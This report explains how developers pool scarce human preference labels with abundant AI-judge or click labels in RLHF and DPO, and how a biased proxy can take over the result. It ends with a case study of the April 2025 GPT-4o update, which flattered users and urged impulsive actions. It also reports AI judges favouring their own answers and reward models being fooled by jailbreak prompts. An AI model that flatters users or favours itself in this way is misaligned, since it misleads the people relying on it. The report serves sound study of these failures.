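# Pooling Scarce Human Preferences with Abundant Proxy Preferences

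## Preference learning and its two kinds of labels

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and after training on many thousands of these choices, the system gives more answers of the kind people chose. Developers of chat assistants use it late in training, once a model can already predict text and imitate written examples. Qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer, and this choice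 is the label.

Developers often train on two kinds of preference labels. Ground-truth labels are comparisons made by the people whose preferences the developer wants the model to learn, and they are slow and expensive to collect. Proxy labels are comparisons from substitutes, such as another AI model or the clicks of casual users, and cost almost nothing. The number of ground-truth labels is n, and the number of proxy labels, usually far larger, is N.

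### From choices to scores

Most methods connect choices to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Every answer has a hidden score r, and only the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the gap is 1 and people should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap.

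A reward model produces these scores. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. They then fit the model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. When the two scores differ by 1, a label that agrees with the model adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged, and a label that contradicts it adds 1.31.

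Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. A wider gap would lower the loss on the 73 labels for A by less than it raised the loss on the other 27. The fitted scores therefore reproduce the frequencies in the labels, whoever supplied them. Real datasets rarely contain the same pair 100 times, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many pairs share.

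### From scores to a trained model

The second step changes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. The obvious aim would be to make its answers score as high as possible. But a reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases the score without limit tends to find answers that score well because the estimate is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this step:

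maximise: average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty (many papers write β). The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by exp(r(y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and A's reward is higher by 1, the best policy produces A 73% of the time when τ = 1. Lowering τ to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises this to 88%, so a modest preference in the data becomes a strong one in the model.

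Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two steps. Their method reads the known form backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, one can also write the rewards in terms of the policy:

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that is the same for every answer to the question

The shared term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

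P(A preferred to B) = σ(τ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − τ log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Maximum likelihood now trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The penalty remains in the formula because every probability is expressed relative to the reference model. The policy still learns any pattern in the labels, as it would with a reward model.

### Where proxy labels come from

Good human data is expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as small. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators an average of $25 an hour and recorded 12 minutes per comparison, so each comparison cost roughly $5. The annotators also wrote reasons on five criteria, so a preference alone would cost less.

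The most common substitute is an AI judge, a language model that receives the question and both answers and picks the better one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected at least 50,000 verdicts from five such judges for about 157 dollars, around a third of a cent each.

Users of a deployed product are another source. Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask the user to choose. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so a developer has to pair it with another rating or use an algorithm that learns from unpaired ratings. Users can supply many labels. Arena (2026), a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, had recorded more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

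Internet forums had collected many votes before chat assistants existed. A developer can pair a highly voted reply with a less popular reply to the same post and treat the difference in votes as a preference. Votes are an imperfect measure of helpfulness, though, because earlier replies have longer to collect them and people also vote for jokes.

Non-expert raters are the last main source. They cost less than doctors or programmers and are easier to find, but they can only judge what they notice, so a fluent answer with a subtle medical error may look fine to them.

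### How well AI judges match people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong LLM judges agreed with humans more than 80% of the time on general chat, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. Two humans agreed with each other about 81% of the time, excluding ties, according to the summary in *MindTailor* (2026).

Newer measurements on harder material show lower agreement with human votes. Han and Kim gave their five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, 4,000 pairs of answers on which Arena visitors had voted. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.22, and the best judge reached 0.30. Some of the shortfall arose because the judges could declare ties but the sample contained no tied human votes, so every tie counted as a disagreement. Greater capability did not improve agreement.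 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, matched the voters better than Opus 5.5 did.

In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked people and three recent AI judges to compare complete data analyses. The judges agreed with the human vote on 66% to 67% of 500 pairs, where chance would give 50%. In medicine, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that AI judges and specialists mostly agreed on the best model but ranked the others differently.

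AI judges agree with people more often when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge only had to decide whether a response violated a stated rule. It agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. An AI judge can probably stand in for people when the criterion is explicit, but much less safely when the question is simply which answer is better.

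### Biases towards length, position and style

Disagreement on this scale would matter less if it were scattered at random, but a good deal of it follows patterns.

The best-known bias is toward length. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, but only 57% after the researchers forced all summaries to a fixed share of the article's length. The longer summaries may have been better, and the researchers had no human labels to check this against. Mikhailov and colleagues had human labels, and ten of their twelve judges picked the longer answer more often than the human annotators did.

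The order of the answers also matters. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the two summaries and allowed no ties, the judges reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article changed which position they favoured. This bias is fairly easy to reduce by showing each pair in both orders and counting contradictory results as ties, as Han and Kim did.

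Many judges also favour text from their own model. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) all eight judges favoured their own medical answers, including judges whose answers ranked near the bottom. Han and Kim found a less consistent pattern at the company level. Compared with human voters, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems by about ten percentage points, while its Haiku 4.5 marked them down by about as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems by almost 25 points. It is a reasonable first guess that a judge will favour its own style, but one has to measure the particular judge's bias.

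Human preference data is biased too. Lambert lists verbosity among its biases, along with sycophancy, the tendency to reward answers that flatter the user or agree with them.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Random label noise flips each label with the same probability regardless of the answers, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button one time in ten. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better answer still wins most comparisons, and more labels make that majority clearer. Systematic bias depends on the answers, as when a judge favors long ones. The judge will keep making the same mistake, so collecting more of its labels makes the mistake look more certain instead of correcting it.

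Han and Kim's data show the two coming apart. They took 23 pairs of AI systems between which voters had a clear favourite, and asked how many verdicts a source needed to name that favourite reliably. For Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. The human votes themselves needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual people. Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the voters' favourite on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples tested, which ran up to 100 verdicts. (Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain part of its poor showing.)

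Adding more judges does not always help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight AI judges scored lower than a single small judge trained on human preferences. Arena likewise reports that a reward model trained on Arena votes predicts new votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading AI judges do. Training on even some data from the target source seems to help more than adding judges.

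### Ground truth for whom?

All these figures measure agreement with somebody's choice, which is treated as correct. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, warn of a "ground-truth illusion", in which researchers merge conflicting human ratings into one number and treat it as the right answer. They re-examined three software engineering datasets and found that raters disagreed on more than a third of the items for every criterion. When six people scored how well a message described a code change, all six gave the same score only 8.5% of the time. No judge could match every rater on such items, which partly explains low agreement figures.

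The choice of target, which the labels themselves can't determine, can even reverse which labels are the ground truth and which are the proxy. Sun and colleagues isolated 37 pairs of data analyses in which AI judges rated one report as having better charts and the other as more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of cases, while human users chose it in 40.5%. If a developer wants to please those users, their votes are the ground truth and the judges' choices are a biased proxy, but if the developer wants sound statistics, the users' votes look more like the proxy.

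Many experiments on mixing labels involve no people, and instead use a stronger model in place of the human and a weaker one as the proxy. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, consists of ratings by a model. Experiments with model labels can still show how well a method recovers one source's preferences with help from another's, but they don't show whether it would work with real people, who contradict one another and change their minds.

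### The pooled loss

The simplest way to use both kinds of label is to put them in one pile and train as if they came from one source. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write out what this does to the training objective:

pooled loss = n/(n+N) × (average loss on ground-truth labels) + N/(n+N) × (average loss on proxy labels)

The loss can be the reward model's or DPO's. The two fractions come from averaging over all the labels equally, a default this report calls count weighting. With 1,000 human comparisons and 99,000 from an AI judge, the human part has a weight of 1%. With 999,000 from the judge, its weight is 0.1%. These weights are the same whether the judge is excellent or poor, because the formula depends only on the number of labels. Frankel and colleagues note that the pooled loss is a biased stand-in for the loss on ground-truth labels unless the proxy labels are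 perfect.

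## What a model trained on pooled labels converges to

Suppose a question has a short answer and a long answer, and the people whose preferences matter choose the long one 40% of the time. The proxy, perhaps an AI judge with a length bias, chooses it 70% of the time. A developer pools n human labels with N proxy labels and trains one reward model on the lot. About 0.4n + 0.7N of the labels favour the long answer, and maximum likelihood reproduces whatever frequency it finds, so with enough data the model's probability for the long answer approaches

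pooled rate = (0.4n + 0.7N) / (n + N)

The pooled ranking matches the human ranking only while this rate is below one half. The rate equals one half when 0.2N = 0.1n, so the ranking flips once N exceeds n/2. With 1,000 human labels, 500 proxy labels produce a tie, and any more put the long answer ahead. Proxy labels can outweigh a larger number of human labels because the proxy's preference is more lopsided, 20 points from an even split compared with 10 for humans. If humans chose the long answer only 10% of the time, the ranking would flip only with more than two proxy labels for every human one.

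The pooled rate depends on N and n only through their ratio. A developer who collects ten times as many labels of both kinds estimates the same pooled rate more precisely.

### From a modest majority to near-certainty

With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 proxy labels, 7,400 of the 11,000 labels favour the long answer, or 67.3%. The reward gap that matches this share is log(7,400/3,600), about 0.72. The policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the long answer by exp(0.72/τ), which is about 1,350 at τ = 0.1, a common setting. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the trained policy produces the long one 99.9% of the time. A policy trained on the human labels alone would produce it 1.7% of the time.

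| Proxy labels added to 1,000 human labels | Pooled rate for the long answer | Reward gap (long minus short) | Policy's rate for the long answer at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.41 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 67.3% | 0.72 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 69.7% | 0.83 | 99.98% |

The first proxy labels added cause most of the damage. Going from 500 to 1,000 proxy labels moves the policy by 38 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 barely moves it. DPO converges to the same policy.

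Pooling changes which side this sharpening favours, but the sharpening happens without pooling too. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a pair on which 51% of people prefer one answer. A policy that maximises reward with no penalty gives that answer every time. They call this extreme version "preference collapse" and show that the usual KL penalty does not reliably prevent it. Sharpening also occurs with honest human labels, which is why a 40% minority in the example shrinks to 1.7%.

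*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same mechanism for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with the exponential weight exp(r/τ) among the reference model's answers. Training can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one, so the cause must be in the labels. Such reward biases were common in the paper's experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tried. The paper also shows that the result depends on the reference model. In the example, the pooled reward raises the share of long answers to 93% if the reference model gives them 1% of the time, but only to about 0.1% if it gives them one time in a million.

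### Random flips keep the ranking

Now replace the biased proxy with a careless copy of the humans, whose only fault is random label noise with flip probability ε. If humans choose the long answer at rate p, the careless copy chooses it at rate (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to

noisy rate − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) × (p − 1/2)

The reward gap can change sign only if ε exceeds one half. With ε = 0.3, the human rate of 40% becomes 46%. Pooling 1,000 clean labels with 10,000 of these noisy ones gives a rate of 45.5%, and the reward gap shrinks from −0.41 to −0.18. The policy at τ = 0.1 then gives the long answer 14% of the time instead of 1.7%. A million noisy labels would raise that to about 17%, and adding more would barely change it.

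So proxy labels can outnumber human labels a thousand to one without changing the humans' ranking. The learned preference is weaker, but a smaller τ would sharpen it again. A developer who knows ε can estimate the human rate from the 10,000 noisy labels about as well as from 1,500 clean ones.

The result extends to many answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that preference learning still ranks answers by their average utility if the noise in people's judgements is independent, has the same distribution for every answer, and meets a mild condition that rules out odd distributions. A rater who is careless only with long answers breaks the assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every answer. This is systematic bias again, even though each mistake may look like a slip.

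### When the proxy takes over

Proxy labels can reverse a human preference only if their bias is large enough to move the pair past 50%. If the bias raised the rate at which the long answer is preferred from 40% to 45%, no number of proxy labels would reverse the preference, though they would still distort its strength. The training set-up must also have three features that allow the reversal.

One assumption is that both sources label similar prompts and answers, so their labels compete. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, assume that the two datasets draw prompts and answers from the same distributions and differ only in the reward behind the labels. In their motivating example, student doctors supply far more prescriptions than an experienced doctor does. The paper concludes that naively training on the combined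 data gives a policy close to the students'. Even an infinite amount of proxy data can, by itself, teach at best the proxy's policy.

The model must also have no way to tell the sources apart. If every training example carried a tag naming its source, a flexible reward model could learn 40% for the human tag and 70% for the proxy tag, and the developer would then score answers using the human tag. The model would still have to learn how the two sources differ from the scarce human labels, but the proxy labels could no longer outweigh them. An accidental tag might partly separate the sources too, for instance if all the human-labelled answers came from an older model with a recognisable style. New answers, which lack that style, may then get the proxy's scores.

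Finally, the developer has to let the number of labels from each source determine that source's weight. In the example, giving each source half the total weight yields a rate of 55%, and the policy still gives the long answer 88% of the time. The human labels need more than two thirds of the weight to keep their ranking, regardless of their number.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that mixing a few human comparisons into a large volume of AI-labelled ones does not, in general, correct the AI's biases and may even reinforce them. The example supports the general claim, since a thousand human labels move the result only from the proxy's 70% to 67.3%, a correction of 2.7 points where 30 are needed.

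### Different prompts and models that are too simple

In real datasets, the two sources rarely overlap completely in the kinds of question they label. If they didn't overlap at all, a sufficiently flexible model could follow each source on the questions it labelled. With partial overlap, the result depends on the mix of labels for each kind of question. Suppose the overall counts stay at 1,000 human and 10,000 proxy labels, but legal questions make up half of the human labels and only 1% of the proxy labels. Legal questions then have 500 human and 100 proxy labels, so the local rate is 45% and the model keeps the human ranking. All other questions have 500 human and 9,900 proxy labels, so the rate is 68.6% and the model adopts the proxy ranking.

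This only works if the model can treat legal questions separately. A reward model that scores answers by length alone, with a single weight for every question, cannot do so. Its best fit is again 67.3%, including on the legal questions where humans supplied most of the labels. Real reward models are much richer, but they also apply features learned on one kind of prompt to another, since otherwise they could not score anything new. The proxy's preference for longer answers can therefore affect scores on prompts that the proxy never labelled.

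A bigger model helps only with the second problem. When both sources label the same inputs and the model cannot see which source a label came from, no model, however flexible, can match both sources where they disagree. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies this case for a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most modern training. The real and synthetic data share their inputs but differ in the rule that assigns the labels. Mixing them at a fixed proportion leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and larger models may make it worse. Training on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards removes this error, so the order of training can matter as much as the proportions.

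### The error of a weighted average

Ranking is one question and accuracy is another. A developer may want the strength of the preference to be right as well, and the sampling error in a small human dataset can be worse than a mild bias in a large proxy one. To compare the two, estimate the human rate for the long answer by a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × human average + w × proxy average

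Let B be the proxy's bias, here 0.3. A single human label has variance v = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the average of n of them has variance v/n. A single proxy label has variance u = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its average has variance u/N. The estimate is off by wB on average, and the variances of independent averages add with squared weights. That gives

expected squared error = w²B² + (1 − w)² v/n + w² u/N

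The first term is squared bias and the other two are variance. Proxy labels reduce u/N towards zero, but they never touch B². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best fixed weight:

best w = (v/n) / (B² + v/n + u/N)

The best weight on the proxy is the variance of the human average divided by the combined mean squared error of both sources. With 1,000 human labels, 10,000 proxy labels and a 30-point bias, that weight is 0.27%, whereas weighting by label count gives the proxy 91%. If the bias were 2 points, so that the proxy chose the long answer 42% of the time, the best weight would be 36%.

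The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points, always with 10,000 proxy labels.

| Proxy bias | Human labels | Humans only | Count weighting | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 1,000 | 1.5 | 27.3 | 1.5 |
| 30 points | 100 | 4.9 | 29.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 points | 100 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Count weighting does very badly in the top two rows and is close to ideal in the last. The best weight never does worse than using the human labels alone, though with a 30-point bias it does barely better. Frankel and colleagues derive a weight of the same form for the gradients used in training, and adjust it during training.

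### The break-even rule

As N grows without limit, count weighting pushes w to 1 and the squared error to B². The human labels on their own have an error of v/n. Pooling therefore beats them only if B² is less than v/n, or

n < v / B²

For the 30-point bias, pooling stops helping at 0.24/0.09, or about 3 human labels. The number is 24 for a 10-point bias and 600 for a 2-point bias. Halving the bias quadruples the number because the bias is squared.

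The three-label threshold is surprisingly low, but it concerns squared error in the estimated rate. Someone who only wants to know which answer people prefer has even less reason to pool when the proxy has a 30-point bias. A majority of three human labels picks the short answer 65% of the time, while a very large pool never does. With the 2-point bias, pooling is better because the proxy's 42% is on the correct side of one half. A large pool then gets the ranking right every time, while a few human labels often would not.

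The rule also applies to one pair, or to a group of pairs that share one rate. A reward model estimates many quantities from the same n labels, so its human-only error is larger than this calculation gives, and the break-even point comes at a larger n. If a thousand human labels are spread over a thousand topics, a moderately biased proxy may still help on each topic.

A small amount of proxy data can help even when a large amount hurts. With 1,000 human labels and a 2-point bias, a huge proxy dataset makes the estimate worse, since 1,000 exceeds the threshold of 600. But if the two sources are about equally noisy, the first few hundred proxy labels improve the estimate, the best number is about 430, and the pooled estimate becomes worse than one from human labels alone only beyond about 1,500. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) concludes that, under equal weighting, the best amount of synthetic data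 is as much as possible if the mismatch is smaller than the sampling error of the real data, and none otherwise. That rule comes from an upper bound on the error, whose variance term rises at first as synthetic data are added and then falls. The two calculations agree on when unlimited proxy data are better than none but disagree about intermediate amounts, where the exact calculation is a better guide than the bound, at least for a problem this simple.

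### Two theories of mixed data

Machine-learning researchers studied this trade-off long before AI judges existed. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a learner with many labelled examples from a source domain and few from the target domain, such as a spam filter trained on other users' mail. The learner minimises a weighted combination of its errors on the two. They bound its error on the target by a sampling term plus a penalty proportional to the weight on the source and to A, a measure of how far apart the domains are. Above roughly d/A² target examples, where d measures the complexity of the model, the bound is lowest when the source gets zero weight, even if the source dataset is infinite. For values typical of their experiments (d = 1,601 and A = 0.715), this threshold is about 3,130 target examples. It has the same form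 as the break-even rule, noise divided by squared mismatch.

One experiment used Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. Intermediate weights on the source and target data beat using only the source, using only the target, or weighting each by its number of examples. Errors were higher when the source products were less like clothing, and more target data shifted the best weight towards the target.

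Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, disagree about ever reaching zero. For estimating d numbers at once with unit noise, they give the error of naive pooling as

(N/(n + N))² × (squared distance between the sources) + d/(n + N)

which is the earlier formula under count weighting with equal variances. They then show that with the best weight, adding surrogate data always lowers the error, however unrelated the surrogate is. They trace this to Stein's paradox, a result from statistics: when estimating three or more averages at once, shrinking them all towards an arbitrary point by the right amount beats leaving them alone.

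The disagreement comes more from the mathematics than from the data. In the 2010 bound, the mismatch penalty grows in proportion to the source's weight, so even a very small weight adds a penalty that may outweigh its benefit. In squared error, the penalty grows with the square of the weight, so a very small weight adds almost no penalty but still reduces the variance. Jain and colleagues describe squared error more accurately, and they criticise the older bounds as too imprecise to show the full benefit. But for a badly biased proxy, the practical advice is nearly identical. In the first row of the table, the best weight lowers the expected squared error by about a quarter of one percent.

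Their experiments show more substantial gains. They trained classifiers on film reviews from IMDB with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as the surrogate, on two image datasets whose categories do not overlap, and on gene data from women with cancer supplemented by data from men. Mixtures with a well-chosen weight generally beat either dataset alone. On the film reviews, adding more surrogate data without weighting it could make the results worse. None of these tasks involved preferences between answers. The closest published test in preference learning may be *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains image-generating models on a mix of human and synthetic labels and compares naive mixing with a version that corrects the synthetic labels. Even with half the labels from humans, the corrected version won 64% of head-to-head comparisons on one model and 61% on another, judged by an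 automated preference score. Its advantage was largest when the synthetic labeller was most biased.

These best weights all depend on B, which nobody knows in advance. With 1,000 human labels, the human average is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so a developer could hardly distinguish a 2-point bias from none. Jain and colleagues choose the weight by testing several on held-out data from the target, or by fitting a formula that predicts the error of each mixture. Both methods use some of the scarce labels.

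Ben-David and colleagues face a related problem. They estimate the distance between domains from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell the two apart. When an AI judge and a human label the same pairs of answers, that classifier has no difference to detect. The disagreement between judge and human falls entirely in a separate term λ, the combined error of the best single model for both sources, and estimating λ requires target labels, which here are the human ones. Ben-David and colleagues could safely ignore λ for product reviews, because "excellent" is praise for both a book and a frying pan, but it can't be ignored when the judge is biased.

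More recent work returns to the case where proxy labels vastly outnumber human ones. In Li and Zou's analysis, the error that remains under mixed training is on the order of the squared proxy share times the squared mismatch. In the long-answer example that is (10/11 × 0.3)², the square of the 27-point gap between 40% and 67.3%. They also prove a lower bound, so a better analysis of the same procedure cannot remove this error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) examines repeated training in which each model generates data for the next. As the ratio of fresh to synthetic data shrinks, the advantage of the best weighting over naive merging grows without limit. The models it studies are much simpler than a language model, but cheap AI labels have made the same imbalance common.

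### The label's source as a hidden variable

Voting theory offers another way to understand the pooled limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. The source of a label becomes hidden context when the developer drops that column from the dataset. A comparison drawn at random from the pool then has a human label with probability n/(n + N) and a proxy label otherwise.

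They prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. With only two answers, the ranking depends only on whether the pooled rate exceeds one half, as in the example. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO.

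Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model. This doesn't show up in the long-answer example because it has only two answers. Suppose we add a very long answer, and each source prefers very long to long exactly as strongly as long to short. The very long answer is then preferred to the short one in 79.6% of pooled comparisons between them. A reward model that matched the 67.3% preference for the longer answer at each step would predict 80.9%. The mismatch is small, but no single set of scores can reproduce all the pooled frequencies exactly.

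The choice of answers to compare also starts to matter. In one of their examples, two equally common types of annotator disagree about answers 1 and 2. When a third answer's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, the answer DPO ranks highest switches from answer 2 to answer 1, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not prevent the switch. A developer who pools human and proxy labels could therefore reverse a ranking by changing which answers it samples, even with n and N fixed.

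Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling two sources. They used a public dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and trained reward models on each half and on both together. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, the helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the pooled model 25.1%. The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness model's ability to recognise helpful answers (68.2% accuracy against 72.6%) but lost much of the harmlessness model's resistance to jailbreaks. With equal amounts of data from each source, the result fell between the two, as the mixture formula would suggest.

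The researchers could detect the conflict by training reward models to output a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for the pool, even though nobody had told the model that there were two sources. A sharp drop like this after adding proxy data would be a simple warning sign, but it could not show which source was right.

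*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that the Borda result describes a limit with infinite comparisons and a fully expressive reward function, while real training sees few comparisons per prompt and relies on a parametric model to infer the rest. The review also notes that Borda count favours compromise answers that no group strongly objects to. That can be attractive when the groups are people with equal claims. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how much average utility various training methods can lose when users differ.

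An AI judge has no such claim, so any compromise between its preferences and the humans' is an error. The theory's pessimism about groups of people also doesn't fully carry over to pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the labels don't show how much each person cared. A developer pooling human and proxy labels has the easier task of recovering the preferences of one known source, and usually has a record of which labels came from it.

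## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This abundant feedback seems to have overridden a more careful signal in a product with hundreds of millions of users, although OpenAI was combining rewards rather than pooling labels.

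The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May, staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. More seriously, according to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

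### What went into the update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

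Clicks had already played some part in training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI described them as a normal part of how it shapes its models and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

Changes that look harmless when tested separately can easily cause a failure when combined. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total reward 0.4 points towards flattery. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the policy flatters 0.25% of the time after any one change, 12% after two and 88% after all three.

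### Why the tests did not stop it

Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model while others kept the old one. Those who got the new model, known internally as HH, liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users favour flattery when they click, a model trained on their clicks will do well on a test that counts clicks. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy.

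Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The company followed the users' reaction rather than the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

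### How well proxy dominance describes it

The feedback was plentiful, easy to collect and systematically biased, which are the main conditions for a proxy to take over. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had sent only ten messages a week and users had rated one message in a thousand, OpenAI would still have received five million ratings a week.

But the number of clicks did not set their influence. In the simplest way of combining rewards, the total is

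total reward = w₁ × primary reward + w₂ × click reward + other terms

and a developer chooses each w. The flattering answer wins once w₂ times its lead on clicks exceeds w₁ times its deficit on the primary reward (leaving out the other terms). A click model trained on a billion clicks enters this sum with the same weight as one trained on a million, and the extra data only make it better at predicting clicks. In the long-answer example, by contrast, every added proxy label shifted the balance automatically.

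A developer can also change the balance without meaning to. If the spread of the click scores doubles, so does their influence at the same w₂. Adding a new term can weaken the primary signal's relative influence even when w₁ doesn't change, which may be what OpenAI meant.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the clicks played a part, because the company has not published the weights before or after the update, the formula that combined the rewards, what the primary signal consisted of, how it turned clicks into a reward, or a test of each change on its own. The evidence that they did comes from OpenAI's 2 May explanation, which is an "early assessment" of what "may have played a part", and from the Times' sources.

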